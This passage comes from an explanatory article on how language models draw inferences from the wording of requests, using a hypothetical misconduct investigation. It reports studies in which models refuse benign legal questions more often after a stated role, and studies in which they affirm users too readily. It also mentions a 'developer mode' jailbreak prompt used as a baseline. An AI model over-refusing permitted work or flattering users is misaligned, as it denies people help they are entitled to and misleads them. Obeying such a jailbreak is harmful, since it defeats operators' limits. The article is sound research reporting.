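| Type of task | 0.569 |

Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to an answered one.

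Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests mainly because their meaning is close to harmful content, rather than because they contain particular keywords. The whole request scored higher than individual words, but attack vocabulary and authorisation scored low partly because they rarely appeared. The published percentages imply that nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none of the 11 attack words. A classifier that looks for those words would therefore miss most refusals, even if models react strongly when one appears.

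The high score for embeddings is consistent with the resemblance explanation but doesn't establish it. An embedding captures topic, tone and any mention of permission, and the classifier could be using any of these. Nobody measured how close the students' requests were to the harmful examples in the models' training.

The classifiers therefore provide little evidence about why mentioning authorisation went with more refusals. A better test would be to try cancelling the inference, for example by having a student add, "I mention this because the competition rules require it." If the model was treating the mention of permission as a sign of guilt, refusals should fall, because the student has given an innocent reason for it. If the model was reacting to a resemblance, the extra sentence should make little difference, or even increase refusals by adding more talk of rules.

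Another problem for the Gricean explanation is that the search for authorisations also picked up weaker signs, such as "our network", "competition" and "defender". A student who writes "our network" is only saying which network they mean, so a hearer has no reason to ask why they mentioned it.

### Legal roles that raise refusals

Sending the same request with and without a stated role measures the role's effect more clearly. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, using legal roles and four small open models. Courts and law firms can run such models on their own computers to keep case files confidential, and an investigator with a personnel file might do the same.

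The researchers took 1,000 questions, 200 each on violence, sex, harm, illegality and unethical conduct, from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful but are benign. They gave each model every question alone and after each of three introductions. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* from June 2026, includes the wording of the introductions. One, adapted from prompts that a real supreme court uses, described the asker as "legal counsel working for a national supreme court" on an official case. Another described the asker as a defence lawyer who needed to understand the matter for a client. The third was a jailbreak saying that the model was in "developer mode" and that the usual restrictions didn't apply.

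In English, both legal introductions significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model. Kucherenko and colleagues report a 2- to 20-fold increase. In the June counts, Apertus refused 4 of the 200 questions about sex without an introduction and 34 with the defence lawyer introduction. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the legal introductions than after the jailbreak. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 questions without an introduction, but the legal roles made no significant difference to its refusals.

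The researchers then tested the supreme-court introduction in French and German. They also used it when asking for the key information in 1,652 paragraphs from the statements of fact in 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table shows the percentage of requests refused without and with the introduction. The figures for the test questions are averages over the five categories.

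| Model | Test questions, French | Test questions, German | Judgments, English | Judgments, French | Judgments, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 46.4 | 16.4 → 52.4 | 18.8 → 69.0 | 12.5 → 23.4 | 25.6 → 28.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.6 → 25.0 | 2.0 → 3.8 | 1.4 → 3.9 | 1.1 → 19.3 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4 → 12.6 | 4.4 → 7.6 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.4 |

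This is much stronger evidence than the competition data. The questions were identical, and the researchers set the models to avoid random word choices, so neither the task nor chance can account for the large differences. But the comparison lacks a neutral introduction, such as "I'm a gardener and I need help with the following," so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the legal role and how much from having any introduction of that kind.

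The results fit resemblance better than Gricean reasoning. A hearer who wondered why somebody mentioned a supreme court would easily find an innocent reason, since the text is a court judgment and prompting guides advise users to state their role. That reason applies equally in every language, but the introduction affected Apertus strongly in French and hardly at all in German, which looks like a product of uneven training. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that benign questions on these topics already lie close to the boundary of what models learn to refuse, and that the introduction pushes some of them over it.

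Small models may be especially prone to this, and newer or larger ones may behave differently. Qwen 3 shows that the effect isn't inevitable even in small models. If a model refuses a request, an investigator can try it again without the introduction.

### How much suspicion a phrase can justify

Even if a phrase is more common among people who mean harm, any one person who uses it may still be unlikely to mean harm, because so few askers do.

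Imagine that 1 asker in 1,000 is malicious and that "I'm authorised to do this" is five times as common among malicious askers as among honest ones. By the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the phrase = 1/999 × 5 = 5/999

The probability of malice is then 5/1,004, or about 0.5%. Malice is about five times as likely when someone uses the phrase, but more than 99% of the people who use it are still honest.

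Suppose that 1,000 of a million askers are malicious, and that 10% of the malicious askers and 2% of the honest ones use a particular phrase. Then 100 malicious and 19,980 honest askers use it. A model that refuses everyone who uses the phrase turns away about 200 honest people for each malicious one, and it doesn't stop the 900 malicious askers who word their requests differently.

At these odds, refusing is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents from one malicious asker is more than about 200 times the benefit it denies to one honest asker. If the model ignored phrasing, the threshold would be about 1,000 times. So the phrase should affect the decision only when the harm falls between those two figures. Outside that range, the model should treat all askers the same, helping them if the harm is smaller and refusing if it is larger.

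What someone asks for usually matters more than how they phrase it. If a request is so unusual that 1 in 10 of the people making it are malicious, a phrase that malicious askers use five times as often as other askers raises the probability of malice from 10% to about 36%.

The factor of five wouldn't stay fixed either. If models became more helpful to people who state an authorisation, malicious askers would start stating one, and doing so would become a stronger sign of malice. If models treated the statement as more suspicious, malicious askers would leave it out. Honest askers are less likely to study which phrases work, so they may keep using one that counts against them.

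### OpenAI's rules on reading intent

Developers can write rules for how their models should treat unclear intent. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, a model should by default interpret requests "helpfully and respectfully, assuming positive intent" and should generally suppose that users want what an average, reasonable person wants. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and again on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes mainly about teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and the limits of what models can do, but don't mention any to the rules on intent.

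Charity has limits. Some content is off limits whatever the asker's purpose, such as instructions for building a bomb. And if a user indicates an illicit purpose, the model should refuse even information that it would give in another context, because OpenAI regards helping as an implicit endorsement. Two examples in the document show the difference:

- A user asks for help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and wants its volume, to be sure of buying enough explosives. The model should refuse.
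- A user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should calculate it, about 4.2 cubic metres, and may add a warning.

Both users need the same calculation, and anyone can look up the formula, so the refusal does little to keep the number from a bomb-maker. The model refuses the first user because of the purpose they state. The second user only mentions a bomb, which is not a reason to refuse under the rules.

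If the user's intent is unclear and nothing else forbids an answer, the model should typically help. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. The document doesn't explain the second rule, but an obvious reason is that a malicious user would lie. An investigator or a culprit might ask, "How could someone delete documents from a shared account without leaving a trace?" In Dana's case, the rules favour answering this question and forbid the reply "Are you planning to do this?"

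The rules do require the model to draw an inference from hints when the danger is to the asker. In another example, a user who has lost their job and can't afford the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possibility of suicide and point the user to help rather than simply name a shop. The user never mentions suicide, but OpenAI counts ignoring the hints as a violation. The difference from the bomb example makes sense because someone who wanted the rope for a clothes line loses only a moment and can say so, while a literal answer to someone in danger could contribute to a death.

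The case for judging askers charitably rests partly on numbers like those above and partly on who should do the judging. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI says that training models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of the social good would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument concerns obedience in general, but it applies more strongly to guesses about character, because an asker can't easily contest a judgment that the model never states. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can turn to models without safety training, while defenders who work within an organisation's rules often can't. They also point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, but a software agent working alone may fail.

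The case for suspicion is that a model can't verify who is writing. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of a user who says they run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists common ones. A shoplifter could send the same message, and a model that always accepted such claims would be easy to fool. That hardly matters here, because the methods are common knowledge. Accepting the claim could be a serious mistake if the answer would give a malicious person a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. But the danger then comes from the content, and a rule that restricts that content for everyone works better than trying to detect liars by their phrasing.

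Such a rule would also shut out people who need the content for their work. One solution is to establish permission outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's Daybreak programme began offering approved cyber-defenders two levels of access in August 2026, for work in "explicitly authorized engagements". Approval of this kind is much better evidence than a prompt that says "I'm on the blue team", which anyone can type, because an attacker would have to deceive the people who grant the access.

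### Askers who seem to want reassurance

Suppose the investigator writes, "I suspended Dana yesterday. Was that wrong?" Taken literally, this is a request for an assessment, but people often ask such questions hoping to hear "no", and a model that assumes so will tend to answer "no". Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, propose that models affirm users too readily partly because they overestimate how often users want reassurance.

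To find out what models assume about users, researchers showed a model a user's message and asked for its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. In one message, the user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by the signs, 30% that they wanted justification while suspecting they might be in the wrong, and 20% that they were rebelling against social norms.

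In three collections of messages about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of users. It appeared in 12% to 16% of responses on average, and in more than a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses to posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In a broader sample of chatbot conversations, the top phrases were mostly about creative writing.

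The models also scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions. The researchers expected some of these, such as seeking validation, seeking emotional support and being right, to accompany sycophancy. They expected others, such as seeking information, to reduce it. The three best models' scores matched human labels moderately well, at about 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

What a model writes about its assumptions might have nothing to do with how it produces its answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for the assumptions inside two Llama models. As a model processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict an assumption score from these numbers:

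predicted score = v · h + b

Here h is the average of the activations over the message, v is a list of weights found during training, and b is a constant. For the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional-support scores.

The weights v also give a direction in which to push the model. While it was writing an answer, the researchers added a multiple of v to its activations:

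new activations = h + α × v

This technique, called steering, strengthens the assumption when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. Cheng and colleagues tried values from −4 to 4 and had a language model rate the answers for three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing of the situation.

- Strengthening the assumptions linked to sycophancy, such as that the user wants emotional support, made answers more validating and more indirect.
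- Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information or practical help made answers less validating, and slightly less inclined to accept the user's framing.
- Strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made answers more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a model pushed away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct.

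Steering through assumptions also harmed answer quality less than steering against sycophancy directly. An automatic measure of quality fell by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% in the worst case for probes trained on sycophancy.

These results show that the directions affect behaviour, but they don't prove that the model holds an assumption about the user. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could have picked up a feature of language that tends to accompany requests for support, such as an emotional tone. Asking for the assumptions can also change the model's answers, which sometimes became more sycophantic when models scored the user first. An audit that uses this method should therefore ask for the assumptions in a separate conversation.

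For Dana, accepting the user's framing is the most dangerous of the three kinds of sycophancy because it includes going along with the claim that she deleted the documents. It was also the kind that steering changed only slightly. On a set of medical questions containing false beliefs about cancer, the effects were weak and inconsistent. Correcting a model's idea of what the investigator wants may make it less soothing without making it more likely to question the premise of "Why did Dana delete the documents?"

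Cheng and colleagues trace the models' assumptions to their training on conversations between people, who may want different things from each other than they want from an AI. To test whether they do, the researchers wrote 48 pairs of messages, each with one version that implicitly sought validation and one that sought objective information. Some participants judged what kind of support the asker wanted from another person. Others imagined sending the message to an AI and said what kind of support they would expect. For the validation-seeking versions, participants chose emotional support or reassurance in 94% of answers about people and 58% of answers about AI. For 50 posts from the forum, the figures were 68% and 54%.

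However, one group judged what somebody else was seeking, while the other said what they would expect to get themselves. A person can hope for comfort from a chatbot and expect only information, so part of the gap between 94% and 58% may come from the different questions. In another test, all participants answered the same question about what the writer of a text wanted, and the text was either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They again inferred more interest in information and practical help when the reader was an AI, so the difference is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

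Even at 58%, a model that takes one of these messages as a request for comfort is more often right than wrong about what people expect, although it is wrong about the other 42%. But an investigator who wants reassurance about suspending Dana still needs to hear that the file doesn't show who deleted the documents.

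## How models' inferences differ from people's

Models and people often react to loaded wording in the same direction. Both tend to accept what a question presupposes, and some of each treat remorse as a sign of guilt. But similar reactions can have different causes, and the cause affects how to correct them. Suppose an investigator writes "Dana claims she was ill," and a model's response is suspicious of Dana. If the model inferred, as a thoughtful person would, that the investigator has grounds for doubt, then telling it that there are none should remove the suspicion. If it reacted that way because "claims" often appears near words about lying, the same explanation may change nothing.

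### What each hearer has to go on

Suppose the investigator asks a colleague, instead of a model, "Why did Dana delete the documents?" The colleague may know that this investigator writes about every suspect as if their guilt were already established. They can ask, "Do we know that she did?" They may remember a meeting last week where everybody agreed that the logs were missing, and so know that Dana's guilt isn't in the common ground. They can also notice that the question amounts to an accusation and decline to go along with it.

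A model usually has only one request and one file, which don't show whether this investigator writes "claims" about everybody. Some products store earlier conversations, and a model can reply with a question, but nobody is available to answer when a company runs hundreds of files through a model overnight.

The model's one advantage is that it doesn't depend on memory, as Loftus's witnesses did.

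Most experiments remove the context people normally have. A participant who reads a short story about strangers has, like a model, only one text and no shared history. A model that matches participants in such an experiment may therefore still fall well short of an office colleague at inferring what a request implies. Human conversation is also an imperfect standard for models, since people expect somewhat different things from an AI than from each other.

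### Noticing an insinuation and refusing it

"Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that two groups are equal, but it also makes boys the standard of comparison, which suggests that boys are naturally better. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied who draws this inference in two experiments with 1,593 participants. In the first, 597 people read a short report of research that found no difference between the sexes. Half read a version with boys as the standard, and half read a version with girls as the standard. They then chose which gender is naturally more skilled at math and copied the part of the report that had influenced them most.

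About 71% of participants copied out one of the comparisons. Of these, 51% chose boys when boys were the standard and 29% when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 77% and 35%. The wording affected both groups, but it had much less effect on people who named it as an influence.

Those people had not simply missed the hint. In a separate test, participants chose which of two sentences a journalist with a given prejudice would write, and judged what a journalist who wrote a given sentence probably believed. Both groups got about three quarters of the answers right. Across the whole sample, people who followed the hint scored 80% on this test, and people who didn't scored 70%. Understanding an insinuation therefore seems to make people more open to it, though some who understand it still reject it.

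The two groups differed clearly only when the hint favoured boys, in line with the stereotype. In part of the second experiment, Holmes and colleagues asked about children from Montana and Wyoming, of whom people have no fixed idea. When Montana was the standard, 65% of participants chose Montana, compared with 43% when Wyoming was the standard. Participants who named the comparison as an influence did not differ clearly from those who didn't. Holmes and colleagues conclude that people reject a hint when it supports a stereotype they object to.

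They call this evidence indirect because it relies on people's later reports about their own judgments. The contrast between the experiments is also uncertain, because the Montana estimate was too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the one for boys and girls. Still, the evidence suggests that a fair reader might plausibly set aside the remark about Dana's promotion because it plays on the image of the resentful employee.

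Making models refuse selectively is harder than making them refuse more. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports tests of methods for rejecting false presuppositions, using several model families and four benchmarks of general and medical questions. Methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions consistently did worse on questions with true ones. The main cause was a fact-checking step that tended to reject whatever it couldn't verify.

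A model with that habit would at least protect Dana, since nobody can verify from the file that she deleted the documents. It would be useless if it also disputed that the documents had disappeared. But the file records their disappearance, so checking presuppositions against the file is easier for a model than checking them against everything it knows.

### Three explanations of sensitivity to wording

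Models may have learned human pragmatic inference from text. What people write depends on what they know and want, so tracking both helps a system predict their words, even if nobody designed it to do so. The finding that models without post-training already draw elicitures fits this account. If so, a model's reaction to the word "claims" is a skill with roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as the human one. The reaction should shrink if the speaker is ignorant or has something to gain, and disappear if the hearer can work out the answer independently.

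A model can get similar results from surface association, which is simpler than representing a speaker. If "claims" often occurs near "false" and "denied", the model can predict text quite well from that link alone. If models work this way, their answers should drift towards a cue word even where the speaker's opinion is irrelevant. A paraphrase with the same meaning could also change the answer, and a familiar word should keep its usual effect after the request redefines it.

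A model may also respond like people because it recognises a known experiment and reproduces the expected result. Training text describes famous psychology experiments many times, including what the participants did. Such a model would respond like people on the textbook version but show little general sensitivity to wording. The resemblance should increase when the prompt names the experiment and decrease when a tester replaces the familiar content.

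| Change to the test | Pragmatic inference | Surface association | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker has something to gain | Effect shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Invented content replaces the textbook content | Effect remains | Effect remains if the cue word does | Effect shrinks |
| The prompt names the experiment | Little change | Little change | Effect grows |
| The model can calculate the answer | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect disappears unless the problem is famous |

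These explanations don't exclude one another. The same model could reason about speakers in one task and follow a cue word in another.

### Whether models take the speaker into account

A good pragmatic reader trusts people less when they profit from being believed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this against human judgments and against a mathematical model of a rational listener. In the mathematical model, a speaker weighs the listener's interests against their own:

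speaker's total reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's own reward

λ is the weight a speaker gives to the listener's payoff relative to their own, from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. Suppose a bad product would cost the listener $10 and earn the speaker a $100 commission. For a speaker with a λ of 0.95, recommending it is worth 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 100 = −4.5, so they have no reason to do it. With a λ of 0.8, the total is +12, so they do have a reason. The listener reasons backwards from this and treats a recommendation from the more selfish speaker as weak evidence that the product is good.

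Wu and colleagues described 16 speakers, combining four relationships to the listener with four levels of payment. Each speaker recommended an option in finance, real estate or medicine, and the models rated how good the option was. Ratings from four large models without special training in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correlated with people's at 0.92 to 0.94. The correlations for three reasoning models were lower, from 0.64 to 0.86.

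The models did much worse on real advertising. Three models rated products from 300 sponsored segments of YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. They also rated how trustworthy each channel was and how much it gained from the deal. Their product ratings correlated only weakly, between −0.01 and 0.19, with what a rational listener would conclude from the trust and gain ratings. After a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.31.

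Nobody collected human ratings of the advertisements, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better. The models may also have relied on what the advertisements revealed about the products, which is reasonable. But the fit was generally better for short transcripts than for long ones, which suggests that models lose track of motives in a longer text. This matters for Dana because the other two account holders benefit if she takes the blame. A model may discount a colleague's accusation when the request states the colleague's interest in one sentence, but not when it has to infer that interest from a long file.

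Conditional sentences test whether a hearer considers how plausible a presupposition is. "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" may presuppose only that Jack has a wetsuit if he dives. Liking coffee has nothing to do with wetsuits, so theories of accommodation predict that someone who hears "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" will conclude that Sara has a wetsuit whether or not she likes coffee.

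In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 90 such sentences and asked 120 people and four models to rate, from 0 to 7, how likely the person was to have the thing mentioned. Everyone was instructed to assume that the speaker was honest and reliable. People still gave lower ratings when the "if" clause was irrelevant, especially when few people own the thing. They apparently relied partly on their own sense of how likely a coffee drinker is to own a wetsuit.

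When GPT-5 was given only the sentences, its average rating rose from 5.83 for relevant clauses to 6.53 for irrelevant ones, whereas people's ratings fell. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a smaller rise. The ratings of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fell as people's did, but their item-by-item correlations with people's ratings were only 0.21 to 0.38. GPT-5's correlation was not significant.

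Another model then scored the written reasoning against a checklist of yes-or-no questions drawn from linguistic theory. When the sentences came with a line of background, GPT-5 met 63% of the criteria, Gemini 61%, Llama 41% and Qwen 39%. Qwen scored lowest even though its ratings best matched people's. Azin and colleagues suggest that its human-like ratings may come from surface patterns, but they acknowledge that fluent explanations may score better on the checklist than good reasoning does.

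GPT-5's ratings can also be interpreted more favorably. They fit the theory of accommodation better than people's ratings do, since a reliable speaker who mentions "her wetsuit" has given good evidence that Sara owns one. The risk is that a model will trust an unreliable speaker just as much. A person who reads "If Dana works late, her accomplice will cover for her" might doubt that Dana has an accomplice, but a model that accepts what every "her" implies would not.

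### Cue words and redefined words

Arithmetic is a good place to look for surface association, because the answer doesn't depend on what the asker thinks. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 problems that compare two people's totals, such as hours worked or money spent, and gave each to six models in 14 wordings. The answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". Some wordings contained one of these words in a question or an introductory remark, and others were neutral. For each answer, they calculated how often a model gave it wrongly:

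drift towards "more" = wrong answers of "more" ÷ problems where "more" is wrong

The models' wrong answers tended to match the cue word. Under neutral wording they hardly ever answered "equal" by mistake, but wording that contained "equal" raised the rate of that error to as much as 94%. The effect was smaller in larger models and in models that worked through the problem before answering. Mentioning that one of the people was, for example, a woman or Black often increased the effect.

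This is what we would expect from surface association, but it doesn't rule out the pragmatic explanation. "Did she spend more?" can hint that the asker thinks she did. The hint is useless to anyone who has done the sum, but a system that hasn't worked out the answer has little else to go on. These models had to answer in one word, and some were close to guessing. Even under neutral wording, the smallest model's drift towards "more" was 93%. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would respond if they had to answer at a glance.

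A stricter test redefines a familiar word. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners each choose to "cooperate" or "defect". In the standard version, each serves one year if both cooperate and three years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Ong also wrote a flipped version in which "defect" has the consequences of "cooperate" and vice versa, so a player who follows the rules should swap choices too.

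The table shows how often two models defected in the first round, in the standard and then the flipped version. Each figure comes from about 20 runs.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, reasoning first | GPT-4o, answering directly | Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | Mistral-Nemo, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Doesn't name it, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% → 35% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
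| Calls the choices "X" and "Y" | 5% → 100% | 25% → 70% | 11% → 75% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, neither model responded to the new rules. Their written reasoning referred to tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy that begins by cooperating. This supports the explanation that they recognized the game, while Mistral's results in the second row could come from recognizing the game or from the word "cooperate" alone. Neither explanation fits a listener who treats words as evidence of what a speaker means, because the speaker had just stated what the words meant.

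The prompts with "X" and "Y" also replaced prisoners with players and years in prison with dollars, so Ong's experiment can't show which change helped. Both models date from 2024, but the problem could still arise in an office. If the investigator explains that "deleted" in this company's records means "moved to the archive", a model that relies on the word's usual associations may keep discussing the deletion as a loss.

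### Famous experiments

In the best-known test of how wording affects decisions, people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the problem describes the outcomes as lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths.

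In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices on this problem and three others with the same structure, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. The models answered without reasoning first. All six were less likely to choose the certain option when the problem described losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

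The models could also read up to four cards with further details before choosing. GPT-4.1's gap then fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. The reductions can't be attributed entirely to the cards, because most of the cards' details counted against the gamble and the prompts with cards had a different format.

In decisions where 198 students had opened at most one card, 69% chose the certain option under gain wording and 49% under loss wording. The comparison with people is rough because the students saw gains and losses in different topics, always with the gains first.

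Recognition explains part of this. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, nearly all their remaining sensitivity came from one scenario, the disease outbreak described in terms of deaths. Chandramouli and Gernand note that the models could be reacting to a familiar problem or to the mention of death. Without cards, every model also showed a gap on the other topics, but these kept the textbook numbers (600, 200 and 400) and so may still have been too familiar.

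Another explanation is pragmatic, since "200 people are saved", unlike "400 people will die", leaves open what happens to the other 400. A reader who takes the first to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer it. That reader should respond the same way to a paraphrase, but some models did not. Depending on the model, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points between wordings with the same numbers and frame.

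*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested recognition directly by running classic experiments in four forms. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the content was either the textbook version or an invented equivalent. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with approximate human figures from earlier research.

| Effect | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
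|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: repeating a group's obvious mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing: preferring certainty more for gains than for losses | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring: basing an estimate on an arbitrary number | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost: continuing because of money already spent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In some conformity runs, the model wrote the correct answer and then changed it to agree with the group. The model can't have been repeating the published framing statistic, because the framing effect was larger on invented content than on textbook content. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so this difference is tentative. The model may still have drawn on the general result expected of framing experiments. Two Llama models barely conformed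 even when the prompt named the experiment.

Naming the experiment may also work as a request. A model told that it is a participant in a conformity study could make the pragmatic inference that the asker wants it to behave like a typical participant. Giving the model the wrong name for an experiment would help separate these possibilities. Bose suggests this test but did not run it.

None of the three explanations covers all these results. Recognition best explains gpt-oss-120B's framing and conformity results, surface association best explains the effects of paraphrasing, and the results from the short stories about paid speakers favour pragmatic inference. The anchoring row is the most relevant to Dana's case because her file resembles no famous experiment. The arbitrary number did not affect the model's answer when the model had the relevant information, but the answer moved almost all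 the way to that number when it had none. Bose notes that following the only available number may be rational. The investigator's wording may likewise be the only thing in Dana's case that points to one suspect.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are insensitive to gain and loss wording, while ordinary conversational models are highly sensitive to it. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference.

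But their loss version doesn't describe the same outcomes in other words. One pair offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. These are different situations, and someone who goes by average outcomes should gamble in the first (4,000 is more than 3,500) and take the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues accordingly scored a model as consistent if it reversed its choice:

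consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is how often the model picks a given option in each version. A high score shows that the model calculates correctly when the payoffs change sign, but not that it would ignore a mere change of wording, so it isn't evidence about framing effects as defined here. The near-zero effect in gpt-oss-120B, a reasoning model, is better evidence about framing effects, but this result comes from one model and doesn't hold when the prompt names the experiment.

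Reasoning helps models only a little with presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions and requests. They phrased each claim at five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. The table shows how often models disagreed with the false claims, averaged over all five levels.

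| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |

With the strongest wording, reasoning models still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. Presupposition is only one cause. The averages include neutral questions, so some failures come from ignorance, and the strongest wording is also a command. Even so, models agreed more often as the wording got stronger, whether or not they reasoned.

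Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 answers in which two reasoning models supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of them and selected or misrepresented evidence in the claim's favour in 43%. Reasoning can therefore lead a model to defend a presupposition as well as to check it. It also made the models give fewer neutral answers, which is a drawback when the right answer is "The file doesn't show who deleted the documents."

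No published experiment appears to test whether reasoning reduces the effect of blame-carrying words such as "claims" or "destroyed". Results on other effects are mixed. Working step by step reduced the drift towards "more" and "less" in tasks that involved arithmetic. But in the flipped prisoner's dilemma without the name, GPT-4o adapted in 7 of 20 runs when it reasoned and 14 of 20 when it didn't, and the reasoning models were worse at judging paid speakers. Reasoning seems to help most when a model can calculate the answer. Nobody can calculate who used a shared account, so reasoning would help there only if the model used it to check the investigator's wording against the file.

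## When an inference from wording is justified

The wording of a request can be evidence about the person it describes. An investigator who asks "Why did Dana delete the documents?" may have seen an access log that isn't in the file, and a model that ignored the phrasing would miss the hint. The same question could come from a standard form or from a colleague with a grudge. How much a model may conclude depends on where the wording came from, what the asker knows, and how someone will use the answer.

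### Recognising, believing and acting

A model that answers the question by listing Dana's motives takes three steps at once. It infers that the investigator assumes she is guilty, treats that assumption as true, and produces an assessment that may get her fired. A model can be justified in taking one of these steps but not the next.

Recognising the presupposition requires only a good understanding of English. It is nearly always worthwhile, since a model can't challenge a claim it hasn't identified.

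Believing the claim requires a reason to think the asker is right. Fisher (2020) makes this point in *Meaning and framing* about speakers who call a glass "half full", which suggests that it is fuller than one might expect. Strictly, the hearer learns only that the speaker believes this. To conclude that the glass is fuller than expected, the hearer must also take the speaker's belief to be reliable.

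Whether to act on the claim depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what the rules allow. A 70% probability that Dana deleted the documents is enough to examine her laptop before her colleagues', but not nearly enough to dismiss her.

Current models seem to confuse separate judgments of this kind. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports an experiment in which models rated the strength of the same short political arguments, from 0 to 1, under different named sources. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when the source was CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation, and 0.64 when it was College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. In some of the written evaluations, doubt that the organisation would make the argument appears to have lowered the argument's score. The experiment did not vary the phrasing,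 and a written evaluation may not reflect how a model reached its score. But a model making the same mistake would take "the investigator suspects Dana" to mean that the evidence against Dana is strong.

### Description invariance

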